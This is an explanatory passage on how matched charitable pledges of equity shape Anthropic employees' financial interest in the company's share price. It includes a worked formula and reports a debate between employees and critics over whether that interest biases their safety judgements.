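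Matching can make this wish stronger. Let *p* be the fraction of her equity that she pledges and *m* the number of dollars the company adds for each dollar. Let *a* be the value she places on a dollar for charity compared with a dollar of her own. If the match rises and falls with the share price, her interest in each dollar of equity is

(1 − *p*) + *a* × *p* × (1 + *m*).

If an early Anthropic employee pledges half her equity to charity, with a three-to-one match, and values a charity's dollar at 50 cents, each dollar of her equity is worth $1.50 to her (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4). Without the pledge, it would be worth $1. If she has $4 million in shares and the price falls by a quarter, she loses $500,000 and her charities lose $2 million. To her that is as bad as a personal loss of $1.5 million, compared with $1 million if she had kept everything.

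The pledge increases her interest in the share price whenever *a* is greater than 1/(1 + *m*), which is a quarter for early employees and a half for later ones. Someone who valued charity less than that would usually prefer to keep the shares. Leaving aside tax relief and the wish to look generous, the people who choose to pledge are therefore those whose interest in the price does not fall as a result.

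Anthropic employees and outside critics have debated how much pledged equity biases the staff who hold it. The employee who pledged half their equity accepted that it was a source of bias but thought the effect was small. Many colleagues had pledged to similar causes, so those causes would gain from Anthropic's success even if this employee held no shares. Refusing the equity would have removed perhaps 1 per cent of the employee's charitable reason to want a high share price. If this is right, an employee paid entirely in cash who cared about the same charities could have almost the same bias.

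The employee also argued that a person who wants to do good has far more to lose from a dangerous decision than from a lower share price. This argument is persuasive when the danger is obvious. Critics replied that the danger will rarely be obvious, since nobody can measure the risks of AI well, and that honest people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. A donor could sincerely conclude that one more release is safe enough and that the money it brings will pay for a lot of safety research.

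Staff's own accounts cannot settle whether equity influences them. The same employee reported never thinking about equity when arguing inside Anthropic for commercially costly measures, and a critic replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job distorted judgement much more than equity did. That may well be true, but a company can change how it pays staff more easily than it can change their friendships.

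Another Anthropic employee, whose job includes shaping Claude's character, took the equity provisionally, for reasons that included future donations, family, security and the freedom to fund independent work. The employee planned to keep personal spending low enough to bear the loss of the shares, and to give them up if the conflict of interest came to seem too serious. This plan relies on the employee to judge their own conflict of interest.

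Some Anthropic employees who sold shares in earlier tender offers reportedly used the proceeds to exercise more options, expecting to have more to give away later. Delaying their donations this way could multiply them if the share price rises, but it also ties the employees' charitable plans more closely to Anthropic's success. A critic objected that money given after a catastrophe would be useless.

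Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, which is a partial remedy. Once any restrictions on selling end, a charity that receives shares can sell them and put the money elsewhere, so it would lose nothing on that gift if the price later fell. A donor with shares left to give would still have a reason to want a high price, as would a charity counting on receiving them.
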